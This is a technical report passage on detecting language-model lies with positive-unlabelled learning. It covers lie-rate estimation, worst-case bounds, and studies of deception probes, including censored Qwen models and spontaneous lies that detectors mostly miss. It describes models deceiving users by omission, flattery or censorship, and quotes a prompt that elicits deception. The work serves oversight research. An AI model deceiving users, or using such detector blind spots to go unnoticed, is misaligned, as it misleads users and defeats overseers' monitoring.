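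There is also a surprising case for leaving honest answers unlabelled. According to a comparison of error bounds that Kiryo and colleagues cite, PU learning is likely to beat learning from *n*₊ labelled positives and *n*₋ labelled negatives when

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} < \frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}}.$$

With 50 labelled lies, 10,000 unlabelled answers and π at 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.013, and the condition holds for up to about 5,800 labelled honest answers. The unlabelled collection is useful because it is large and consists mostly of honest answers. But the comparison assumes SCAR and a known π. An uncertainty of around one percentage point is also large when a detector that flags nothing has an error of only 2%.

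### When a perfect detector is among the candidates

If some detector in the family the company is considering makes no mistakes, the company doesn't need to know π. It discards every detector that misses a labelled lie, then chooses the remaining one that flags the fewest unlabelled answers. Mansouri and Ben-David trace this rule to Liu and colleagues (2002).

Suppose one detector flags all 50 labelled lies and 900 of the 10,000 answers, another flags all 50 lies and 200 answers, and a third flags 49 lies and 150 answers. The rule picks the second, which flags the fewest answers of the two that catch every labelled lie. A detector that catches every lie in the collection must flag at least a share π of the answers, because that is the share that are lies. Any further flags are false alarms, so among such detectors the one with the fewest flags has the fewest false alarms. The rule is closely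 related to the PU risk, which adds up flagged answers and missed labelled lies but gives a missed lie a finite penalty instead of rejecting the detector.

The rule would happily select the memorising detector if that were a candidate, so the family has to be limited. The usual measure of its flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of points that its members can divide into two groups in every possible way. For linear probes with a constant term, *d* is the number of inputs plus one. Mansouri and Ben-David give a new proof that, under SCAR, the rule reaches an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the numbers of labelled lies and of unlabelled answers are both of order

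$$\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

They also prove that this is close to the best possible. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled positives, however many unlabelled examples it has. Their lower bound for unlabelled examples has the same form but replaces *d* with a new quantity, the claw number. The claw number measures how many points the family can exclude from arbitrarily large sets while accepting the rest, whichever points are chosen. It is never larger than *d*.

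When lies are rare, the detector needs fewer labelled lies than the overall ε suggests, because in the proof they only have to limit the share of lies it misses. If the company accepts missing a tenth of the lies, it needs on the order of *d*/0.1 labelled lies, leaving out constants and logarithms. That is about 110 for a probe with ten inputs and 41,000 for one with 4,096. The missed lies would make up 0.2% of all answers, so the company also needs on the order of *d*/0.002 unlabelled answers, or about 5,500 and two million respectively. These figures are derived from a worst-case theorem, and a real probe may need far fewer examples, but they do suggest reducing the number of inputs before training on 50 lies.

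Without the assumption of a perfect detector, the required numbers grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, even when π is known. If π is also unknown, more data may not help. Mansouri and Ben-David consider a single kind of answer that is a lie either 2% or 98% of the time. The labelled lies and unlabelled answers look the same in both cases, so the data cannot show whether to flag it. They prove that with π at 2% and no further assumptions, no method can guarantee an error less than 49 times that of the best detector in the family. If the best detector had an error of 0.1%, no method could guarantee an error below 4.9%, whereas flagging nothing would have an error of 2%.

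Even these limited guarantees depend on SCAR, and the requirements increase when the labelled lies are not typical.

### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector trained only on true statements usually cannot succeed. This is inconvenient because known truths are easier to collect than known lies. Their proof concerns a task modelled on language identification, a problem from the 1960s in which a learner sees correct sentences of an unknown language and must identify the language.

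In their version, each "language" is the set of all statements true in some possible world. The learner has a list of candidate worlds and eventually sees every statement true in the real world, one at a time and in any order. It can check whether a given statement is true in a candidate world and whether the language model would produce it. After each new statement it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. By Theorem 2.1, this is possible exactly when the learner could identify the real world from the same statements, which very few collections of worlds allow.

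An example constructed for this report shows the difficulty. Suppose a computer program either runs forever or eventually stops, and the model claims, for every number *n*, that the program runs for at least *n* steps. If the program runs forever, every claim is true. If it stops after 1,000 steps, the claim about step 1,001 is false, but a list of true claims shows only that none beyond step 1,000 has appeared yet. A detector that never treats this absence as evidence of stopping will be wrong about programs that stop. A detector that does can be wrong repeatedly about a program that runs forever, because each new true claim may arrive just after the detector has switched its answer to "stops". A single labelled falsehood, "at least 1,001 steps", would show that the program stops.

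By Theorem 2.3, detection is possible for every countable collection of worlds if the learner eventually sees every statement with a correct label. The procedure in the proof uses only the labelled falsehoods. It checks whether the model would produce any statement labelled false so far, and if the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually be among those statements.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled falsehoods are fundamentally necessary for reliable hallucination detection. I don't think this follows for PU learning, because the unbiased PU risk works just as well when true statements are the labelled class, given a fair sample of them and the right class prior. The impossibility result concerns a detector that gives one verdict on everything the model could ever produce, so a single falsehood among a million truths changes the correct verdict. A PU detector judges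 individual answers and may make some mistakes. Their setting also has no class prior and no limit on how much data the learner sees, and it allows almost any collection of possible worlds, whereas PU guarantees restrict the family of classifiers. They expect their results to carry over to randomly generated data, but the detector would still have to give one verdict on all the model's output, and the theorem would still concern falsehoods rather than lies.

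### PU learning on lies in a board game

*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) applied PU learning to lies people told while playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had collected the data for *It Takes Two to Lie*. They gathered 17,289 messages from twelve games and had the players mark each message as truthful or a lie before sending it. Under 5% of the messages were lies.

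PU-Lie combines features from BERT, an older language model that stays fixed during training, with measures such as hedging, pronoun use and the players' scores. It has only 1,345 trainable parameters. Kuwar and colleagues trained it with a PU loss and π set to 0.05, and report a macro F1 of 0.60. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for lies and truthful messages, each of which combines precision and recall. The best of their six other models, with about 1.2 million trainable parameters, reached 0.547.

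This is reasonable evidence that a very small classifier on fixed features can compete with much larger networks when there are only a few hundred lies to learn from, but weak evidence for the PU loss. The other models differ from PU-Lie in architecture and features as well as loss, and Kuwar and colleagues did not train the same small model with an ordinary loss. They also describe tuning the decision threshold only for PU-Lie, which could account for much of the gap. Their simplest baseline scored 0.39, lower than the 0.478 that Peskov and colleagues got on their own test games by calling every message truthful.

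The best model in the original study, by Peskov and colleagues, reached a macro F1 of 0.572, and the human recipients reached 0.581, so PU-Lie's lead over earlier work is smaller than its own comparison suggests. PU-Lie may also be no better than that model at finding lies. Kuwar and colleagues give no separate F1 for lies, but if the F1 for truthful messages were 0.95, PU-Lie's macro F1 of 0.60 would imply 0.25 for lies, compared with 0.27 for the earlier model.

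A more basic problem is that the senders labelled every message in the dataset, so the PU loss has no missing labels to make up for. If the "unlabelled" set in the loss is the whole training set, the correction for hidden lies cancels and leaves almost exactly the ordinary supervised loss. If the set contains only the truthful messages, the loss corrects for hidden lies that aren't there, which, with a symmetric loss, weights errors on lies about twice as heavily as usual.

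A proper test would hide the labels of a random three-quarters of the lies, train the same small model with an ordinary loss and with a PU loss, and tune both thresholds the same way. Elkan and Noto's identity suggests that, with enough data, the two trained models would rank the messages almost equally well. Any advantage of the PU loss would then have to come from how it sets the threshold or how well it works with a small sample.

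## Estimating how often a model lies

The corrected threshold, the PU risk and a detector's precision all depend on π, the share of lies among the model's answers. The company has to estimate π separately from training the detector. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a learner that minimises the PU risk over both π and the detector will set π = 1 and flag every answer, because that gives an estimated error of zero. Even with unlimited labelled lies and unlabelled answers, the company can only narrow π down to a range.

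### Three lie rates that fit the same data

Suppose a detector scores each answer as either high or low. Of the labelled lies, 80% score high, and of the unlabelled answers, 26% do. Suppose also that the labelled lies are typical of all lies, and that both samples are so large that the two percentages are exact. If *h* is the share of honest statements that score high, the mixture formula gives

$$0.26 = 0.8\,\pi + (1-\pi)\,h.$$

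This is one equation with two unknowns, and many lie rates satisfy it:

| Lie rate π | Honest statements that score high | Honest statements that score low | High-scoring answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| 32.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Every rate from 0 to 32.5% fits equally well. Above 32.5%, the lies alone would produce more high scores than the company observes, so *h* would have to be negative.

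A more detailed score would not raise the lower end of the range, because the company could count a random share of the lies as honest without changing the distribution of the remaining lies or of the whole collection.

### The assumption that selects the highest rate

The data do determine the top of the range. It is the lowest value that the ratio of all answers to lies takes anywhere,

$$\pi_{\max} = \min_x \frac{p(x)}{p_+(x)},$$

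which in the example is the smaller of 26/80 and 74/20, or 32.5%. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, introduced irreducibility, the condition under which the true rate equals this maximum. In terms of the ratio, it requires kinds of answers, possibly very rare ones, among which honest statements are as scarce relative to lies as one likes.

In the example, irreducibility means that honest statements never score high, so it selects 32.5%. If 20% of them do score high, the true rate is 10% and the estimate is more than three times too large. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the general formula for the error,

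$$\pi_{\max} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\beta,$$

where β is the largest share of the honest distribution that could pass for lies. Here β is 20/80, or 25%. They also note that nobody can check irreducibility from PU data, because doing so would require a sample of the unlabelled-only class.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives an equivalent formula that may be easier to apply. It is π_max = π/*s*, where *s* is the highest probability of being a lie that any answer has, given its features. If even the most suspicious answers are only 50% likely to be lies, a method that relies on irreducibility will give twice the true rate, however much data it uses. The detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.5% of the company's answers. Using only those flags, the company would estimate a lie rate of 6.5%/80%, or 8.1%, when the true rate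 is 2%.

Some estimators need a stronger condition than irreducibility, such as an anchor set, which is a region that contains a nonzero share of the lies and no honest statements. If lies and honest statements follow two bell curves of equal width, irreducibility holds but there is no anchor set, because honest statements become ever rarer relative to lies far out on the lies' side but never disappear. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) generalises the anchor set to a condition called separability. It requires a function whose average over honest statements is close to the function's minimum and whose average over lies is higher by a fixed margin. Bekker and Davis rank the conditions from strongest to weakest as non-overlapping classes, anchor sets, separability and irreducibility.

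### Labelled lies or labelled truths

Irreducibility requires a region of activations that holds examples of the labelled class but practically none of the other class. This seems much more plausible when the labelled examples are honest statements than when they are lies. A model that lies under pressure will still do arithmetic and summarise documents honestly, and the activations for those answers are probably unlike those for any lie. A region that holds practically only lies would need some feature that many lies share and that honest mistakes, guesses and fiction all lack. Some lies may also be designed to resemble honest statements.

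Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem in radiation detection, where background radiation covers a wider range of energies than the source of interest, so no energy belongs to the source alone. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), irreducibility holds for two bell curves with different centres if the labelled class is at least as spread out as the other. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues show in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) that it fails if the labelled class is narrower, although the error shrinks very quickly as the centres move apart.

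Suppose the true lie rate is 2% and honest statements have twice the standard deviation of lies. The density ratio then gives an estimated lie rate of 27% when the two centres are two of the lies' standard deviations apart, 5.4% at four, and 2.1% at six. If the labelled examples were truths instead of lies, irreducibility would hold at all three distances.

The direction of the error also differs. Labelled lies give the highest lie rate that fits the data, and labelled truths give the lowest. Suppose the true rate in the example is 10% and the company has labelled honest statements, 20% of which score high. The share of honest answers can then be at most 74/80, or 92.5%, so at least 7.5% of the answers are lies. (With typical samples of both classes, the company could solve for 10% directly.)

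When lies are rare, estimating the lie rate takes far more data with labelled truths than with labelled lies. Suppose a region contains 30% of the honest answers and no lies. If 2% of all answers are lies, the region contains 29.4% of all answers, and the estimate depends on the small difference between 30% and 29.4%. With 10,000 labelled truths and 10,000 unlabelled answers, the standard error of the estimated lie rate is about two percentage points, as large as the rate itself. If a region instead contained 30% of the lies and no honest answers, 50 labelled lies and the same 10,000 unlabelled answers would give a standard error of about half a percentage point.

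Some of the labelled lies may also be honest statements with the wrong label. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, derive the lie rates that are possible when this happens. If only 90% of the labels are correct, the maximum rate in the example falls from 32.5% to about 29%. If the share of correct labels is also unknown, they choose the solution that makes the two classes as different as possible, which requires irreducibility in both directions. In the example, this solution treats every high-scoring answer as a lie and every low-scoring one as honest, so the lie rate is 26% and a fifth of the labels are wrong.

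### How the estimators work

Most estimators try to find π_max, so they share its error when irreducibility fails. Many train a classifier to separate labelled lies from unlabelled answers and then use only its scores, because distributions over thousands of activations are hard to estimate. Jain and colleagues prove that using only the scores leaves π_max unchanged if the classifier ranks answers as well as the ideal one would. A worse ranking mixes honest statements into the highest scores, which can only raise the estimate.

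Elkan and Noto's estimator uses the classifier's average score on held-out labelled lies as the label frequency *c*, then derives π from it. This estimate of *c* is correct only if the classes do not overlap. If they overlap, some lies score lower because they resemble honest statements, so *c* is underestimated and π is overestimated.

Another early method, partial matching, scales the lie distribution up or down until it fits the whole collection as closely as possible. If fit is measured by the Pearson divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, the best match in the example is about 40%, more than the data allow. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) notes that partial matching tends to overestimate when classes overlap. It describes a remedy by du Plessis and colleagues, a penalty that excludes any rate implying more lies of some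 kind than there are answers of that kind. In the example, the penalty would lower the estimate to 32.5%, but not to 10%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' method tests candidate rates using a kernel, which measures how similar two answers are. The kernel lets the method represent a collection as a single point, the average of its answers in a space with very many features. For each candidate rate, the method subtracts that share of lies from the collection and rescales the remainder, which should give the point for honest statements. It then measures the distance from the result to the nearest point that a real collection could produce. In the example, a candidate rate of 40% would imply that −10% of honest statements score high, and the nearest possible value is 0%.

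With unlimited data and separability, the distance is zero up to the true rate and positive beyond it. In finite samples the distance rises gradually, so the method picks the rate at which either the distance or its slope crosses a threshold. If separability holds exactly, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller sample's size. But the proof requires thresholds that depend on the true rate and, for the slope, also on the margin between the classes. The company knows neither the true rate nor the margin.

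Newer methods simplify the calculation. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) replaces the search with an explicit kernel formula. The formula applies to a new collection whose share of positives may have changed, and it has an error bound that users can calculate. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) estimates the density ratio directly and takes its extreme value, but this still relies on irreducibility.

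### Best-bin estimation and slow convergence

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, look for a threshold above which nearly every answer is positive. The company would train a classifier on part of its data and score the rest. For each threshold, it would divide the share of unlabelled answers above the threshold by the share of labelled lies above it. With *r* for recall and *q* for the false-positive rate, this ratio equals

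$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{q}{r},$$

so it is exactly π if no honest statement scores above the threshold. A higher threshold usually excludes honest statements faster than lies, but it also leaves fewer labelled lies to count. The method therefore adds an allowance for chance, which grows as *r* falls, and uses the threshold with the lowest total. The estimate is the ratio at that threshold, without the allowance.

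Consider a detector whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is 0.92. If 2% of the answers are lies, the ratio depends on the threshold as follows:

| Lies above the threshold | Honest statements above the threshold | Estimated lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| 16% | 0.13% | 2.8% |
| 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.1% |

Irreducibility holds here, so the ratio does approach 2%, but only at thresholds that exclude nearly all the lies. With 50 labelled lies, the estimate of 2.1% would rest on about one of them. The allowance for chance prevents the estimate from resting on so few lies, but it also pushes the estimate well above 2%. With 50 labelled lies, 10,000 unlabelled answers and a confidence level of 90%, Garg and colleagues' formula selects a threshold that catches about 71% of the lies, where the ratio is about 12%. With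 5,000 labelled lies, the ratio at the selected threshold is still about 6%.

Other estimators have the same problem. Garg et al. and Yao et al. both cite a proof that, under irreducibility alone, convergence to the true rate can be arbitrarily slow. The answers needed to identify the true rate can be so rare that a sample of any given size is unlikely to contain them. An anchor set guarantees faster convergence because a fixed share of the lies then falls in a region with no honest statements.

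### Errors on benchmarks

Garg and colleagues compared several estimators on film reviews and small photographs. In their full method, (TED)ⁿ, best-bin estimation alternates with further training of the classifier. In each round, the method sets aside the unlabelled examples that look most positive, up to the estimated share, so that the classifier does not learn to call them negative. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

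| Method | Film reviews | Ten kinds of object, split into two groups | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (TED)ⁿ | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Best-bin estimation alone | 1.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Elkan and Noto's estimator | 12 | 19.2 | 22.6 |
| Kernel method | – | 16.8 | 33.1 |

The true share of positives was 50% in every case, so we can learn little from these results about rare lies. An error of 0.8 percentage points is small when the true rate is 50%, but it is 40% of a 2% lie rate. Yao and colleagues' formula also implies that the same overlap between classes causes an upward error about twice as large at a 2% rate as at a 50% rate.

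The accuracy of the estimate depends as much on the classifier as on the estimator. With a simpler network, the error of (TED)ⁿ on the ten kinds of object rose from 2.6 to 22.5 points. Garg and colleagues used labelled positives and negatives to decide when to stop training the classifier for best-bin estimation alone and for Elkan and Noto's estimator, so the figures for those two methods also benefit from labels.

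### Replacing irreducibility with other knowledge

Zhu and colleagues' formula suggests that the company could correct π_max by multiplying it by *s*, the probability that one of its most suspicious answers is a lie, to get π. If an auditor checks a random sample of the most suspicious answers and finds that 31% are lies, the corrected estimate is 31% of 32.5%, or about 10%.

The SuMPE method applies the same idea to any existing estimator. It needs an upper bound on the probability that each answer is a lie. It keeps each unlabelled answer with a probability equal to that bound, runs the estimator on the kept answers, and multiplies the result by the share kept. If the bound is exact for some suitable group of answers, the result converges to the true rate. A loose bound still helps. If the auditor knew only that at most half of the high-scoring answers are lies, the estimate would be about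 16%, which is too high but much closer to the true rate than 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues tested SuMPE with four estimators on data that violated irreducibility, and it reduced the average error in 38 of 40 comparisons. To use SuMPE, the company would have to label some answers of both classes, but only in the region where lies are most common. An auditor who overlooked lies there would set the bound too low, and the estimate could fall below the true rate.

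Yao and colleagues' regrouping method is meant to avoid the need for extra labels. It counts a small group of lie-like honest statements as lies, so that the remaining honest statements no longer overlap with lies in that region. If the true rate in the example is 10%, moving all the high-scoring honest statements into the lie group would give an estimate of 28%. But the company cannot pick out those statements. According to Zhu and colleagues, the practical version instead copies the 10% of unlabelled statements that look most like lies into the labelled sample. If 2% of the unlabelled statements are lies, at least four-fifths of the copies would be honest. Zhu and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of this version underestimates the rate when irreducibility holds.

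Chen and colleagues avoid estimating π. They train a classifier so that the unlabelled answers, weighted by their predicted probability of being positive, resemble the labelled positives. This determines the probabilities only up to a common factor, so the method scales them until the highest one equals 1, which assumes that some answers are certain to be lies. In the example, the scaled probabilities average 32.5% over the collection, so the method makes the same error as the others, although it doesn't report a lie rate. If the most suspicious answers are only 95% likely to be lies, Chen and colleagues' guarantee allows up to five percentage points of extra error. When 2% of answers are lies, a detector that flags nothing has a total error of only 2%.

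### The cost of a wrong estimate

The factor of 49 that Mansouri and Ben-David derive for a lie rate of 2% is one case of a general limit. If π is unknown, no method can guarantee an error lower than

$$\frac{\max(\pi,\, 1-\pi)}{\min(\pi,\, 1-\pi)}$$

times that of the best detector in the family, and they describe a method that comes arbitrarily close to this factor with enough data.

The proof relies on the learner being unable to tell whether a certain kind of answer is a lie 2% or 98% of the time. A company that knows lies are a minority can rule out the 98% case. It then leaves these answers unflagged, which is the best decision in the 2% case, so the proof no longer applies to it.

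Knowing that lies are a minority is still not enough in general. In the example of the detector with high and low scores, the company would see the same data whether the lie rate was 10% or 32.5%. If the rate is 10%, flagging the high-scoring answers gives an error of 20%, twice the 10% error from flagging nothing. If the rate is 32.5%, flagging nothing gives an error of 32.5%, five times the 6.5% error from flagging the high-scoring answers.

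A rough guess at π improves the guarantee. Mansouri and Ben-David's method chooses the detector that minimises the share of the collection it flags plus γ times the share of labelled lies it misses. They suggest setting γ to twice the guess. Substituting the mixture formula shows what this does. For a detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *q*, the quantity equals

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,q + (\gamma-\pi)(1-r),$$

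whereas the true error is (1 − π)*q* + π(1 − *r*). The method therefore treats each missed lie as (γ − π)/π false alarms. Their upper bound on the error, apart from a term that vanishes with more data, is the error of the best detector multiplied by either this weight or its inverse, whichever is larger. For a true rate of 2%:

| Guess | γ | False alarms that count as much as one missed lie | Factor in the upper bound |
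|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0 | no guarantee |
| 1.5% | 3% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2% | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| 12% | 24% | 11 | 11 |

A guess of 5% thus gives a factor of 4. If the best detector has an error of 0.5%, the method guarantees an error of at most about 2%, which the company could get by flagging nothing. A guess of 1% is closer to the truth but worse, because the method then does not penalize missed lies. Below 1%, it would favour detectors that miss lies.

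A company that considers a missed lie much worse than a false alarm might accept the detector it gets by guessing 5%. But with that guess, it would miscalculate the detector's precision, which equals π times the recall, divided by the share of answers flagged. For the detector that catches 80% of the lies and flags 6.5% of the answers, the company would calculate a precision of 62%, when the true figure is 25%.

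## When the labelled lies are not typical lies

Most guarantees for training a detector or estimating π depend on SCAR, the assumption that every lie is equally likely to receive a label. SCAR is implausible for all four main sources of labelled lies from language models: instructions to lie, role-play, models trained to lie, and monitors that catch lies during use.

### Where labelled lies come from

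Instructed lies are the easiest to collect. A researcher tells the model to deceive and either records what it writes or supplies the text as well. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) place the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They train a probe to tell apart the model's activations on the two versions, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe reads the model's state before the statement is complete. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a pair in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Both versions state that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, and the one that follows an instruction to give false information is labelled deceptive even though it is true. These labels reflect which instruction the model received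 more than whether it lied. A lie that a deployed model tells to please a user follows no such instruction, so it cannot enter the labelled set.

Role-play raises a different problem, because lines spoken in character may not be lies. A model that plays a swindler in a story says things it takes to be untrue, but the reader knows that it is fiction. Labelling such lines as lies may violate PU learning's assumption that every labelled example belongs to the positive class. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

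Researchers also train models to lie or keep a secret, so they reliably know when the model is lying. But they choose what it lies about. Casademunt and colleagues also warn that the training may leave a narrow trace in the network that is easy to detect for reasons unrelated to lying in general.

Lies that an existing monitor caught have the advantage of coming from the deployed model itself, but the propensity of each lie is then the chance that the monitor catches it. A new detector trained on these lies will learn to imitate the monitor and miss the same kinds of lies. If the monitor also reads data that the new detector cannot, such as the logs of the model's tools, even SAR may fail, because the propensity depends on more than the detector's features. These points follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

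### A kind of lie that never gets a label

Suppose another company's model lies in 10% of its answers. In 3% of answers it denies something it believes, and in another 7% it flatters the user by agreeing with a claim it believes is false. The company's monitor catches half of the denials and none of the flattery. For simplicity, assume the model's activations perfectly separate denials, flattery and honest answers.

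An estimator of the lie rate divides each kind of answer's share of the whole collection by its share of the labelled lies, and takes the lowest ratio. Denials make up 3% of the collection and 100% of the labelled lies, so their ratio is 3%. Flattery never appears among the labelled lies, so it puts no limit on the estimate. With unlimited data, the estimator returns 3%.

This error can occur even when irreducibility holds, as it does in the example, where no honest answer resembles a lie. When the classes don't overlap, the definitions imply that the estimate equals the true rate multiplied by the average propensity and divided by the highest propensity. Here the average is 15% and the highest is 50%, which gives 3%. For the auditor who confirmed 40% of the blatant lies and 10% of the subtle ones, the estimate would be 1.25% instead of 2%. Overlap between the classes raises the estimate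 and uneven labelling lowers it, so an estimate might look plausible only because the two errors have cancelled.

The detector goes wrong in the same way. Flattery never carries a label, so a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled answers gives it the lowest possible score, the same as for honest answers. The non-negative PU risk, which estimates a detector's error from the labelled lies, the collection and an assumed lie rate, makes the mistake look like success:

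| What the detector flags | Estimated error if π is taken to be 3% | Estimated error if π is taken to be 10% | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Denials and flattery | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Denials and as many honest answers as there are flattering lies | 7% | 0% | 14% |

Using its own estimate that 3% of its answers are lies, the company would prefer the detector that misses 70% of the lies to the perfect one. Testing on held-out labelled lies would not help, because they are all denials and the detector catches every one. If the company learned that the true rate is 10%, it would know that 7% of its answers are lies unlike any it has labelled. It still would not know which answers those are, and all three detectors would look equally good.

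### Instructed and spontaneous lies

The most direct evidence that this happens with real models is in an appendix to Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which compares lies told on instruction with spontaneous ones. In the scenarios, an assistant's background information includes an embarrassing fact, such as a security breach, and a user asks a question to which that fact is relevant. To get deceptive answers from two Llama models, the researchers usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response". Another model judged each answer without seeing the added instruction. Among the test answers it judged deceptive, 271 of the 2,979 from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model were spontaneous, meaning that the prompt had no added instruction.

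Over all the deceptive answers, the detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. Hollinsworth and colleagues then compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same prompt, and calculated how often the deceptive one got the higher score:

| Detector | Smaller model, spontaneous lies | Larger model, spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
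| Trained on answers written in advance by others | 0.54 | 0.53 |

For instructed lies, the corresponding figures were all between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

This does not show in the pooled scores because few of the test lies were spontaneous. AUROC over a mixture of lies is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the lies. A detector that ranked instructed lies perfectly and spontaneous ones at random would score 0.98 on the larger model's test set, matching the reported figure. If most lies in deployment are spontaneous, the score there could be close to 0.5.

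Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence of a broken detector, because the spontaneous lies are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. When a religious leader in one scenario asks a logistics system whether donation shipments are safe, both the truthful and the deceptive answer state that explosives had passed through undetected, and the detector scores both at 0.09. Some of the spontaneous lies may not count as lies under the strict definition.

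Doubtful labels could therefore explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. If the detector were perfect on every pair with a real difference and performed at chance on the rest, a score of 0.61 would require 78% of the pairs to have no real difference, and a score of 0.53 would require 94%. Detectors trained mostly on instructed lies probably miss subtle deception, but how well they detect blatant spontaneous lies is uncertain. Which explanation is right matters less for SCAR, because the spontaneous cases differ from the labelled ones either way.

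Natarajan and colleagues found large differences even among lies that researchers had provoked. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%. When they repeated the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

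They then wrote 23 pairs of instructions based on a published taxonomy of deception, including pairs for bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard pair, which asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. This last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its score on the test data, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. They report that targeted probes often beat the standard one on synthetic data when the type of deception was known in advance.

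The benefit of matching varied widely. On a dataset in which the prompt explicitly asked the model to lie, the AUROC was 0.984 with the standard pair and 0.985 with the best match. On MASK questions about well-known facts, where the model has an incentive to lie, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

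Probes trained on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the lies, and the main difficulty was having the wrong labelled examples. Some of these probes may, however, have relied on quirks of a dataset instead of deception. A company that knows which kind of lie it fears could collect labelled lies of that kind. Those examples would help less with a kind that nobody has thought of.

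### Lies that nobody asked for

Censored Chinese models give false answers without researchers having to instruct or train them to lie. Casademunt and colleagues studied two Qwen3 models that often say false things about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. They wrote 90 test questions on 12 such subjects and collected more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

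There is good evidence that the models have learned more than their usual answers reveal. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller model each question ten times, its answers revealed 26% of the facts. After they fine-tuned it to be honest about unrelated matters, its answers revealed 73%. The usual test for belief relies on a model's answers when nobody pressures it. These models give false answers even to plain questions, so the test would often record a false belief or no belief at all.

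This study is the main evidence against the view that probes trained on instructed examples learn nothing about other lies. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on 306 pairs like the one about the blue whale. None of the training statements concerned censored subjects, yet the probes could classify the censored answers. Another method, asking the model to judge the answer as if another model had written it, came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. The probes did nearly as well as this method on the smaller model. On the larger model they did worse but were still useful.

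The transfer had some help from the target problem. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instructions and every layer, and chose the wording that worked best on three evaluation sets, one of which contained answers to ten development questions on censored subjects. Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of wording could matter a great deal. The test also left out answers on which different measures of accuracy disagreed, so the remaining cases were probably clearer than the omissions and euphemisms in Hollinsworth and colleagues' data. Together, the studies suggest that instructed examples can help detect plain falsehoods that nobody requested, but help much less with subtle deception.

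### Correcting for uneven labelling

If the company knows the propensity of each labelled lie, it can correct for uneven labelling by giving more weight to lies that were less likely to be labelled. The auditor who confirmed 40% of the blatant lies and 10% of the subtle ones had 40 blatant and 10 subtle examples. Weighting each blatant example by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and each subtle one by 1/0.1 = 10 recovers the true count of 100 lies of each kind.

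Bekker and colleagues build this weighting into the estimated risk. For a collection of *n* answers,

$$\hat R(g) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{labelled}} \left(\frac{1}{e_i}\,\ell(g(x_i)) + \left(1-\frac{1}{e_i}\right)\ell(-g(x_i))\right) + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(-g(x_i))\right],$$

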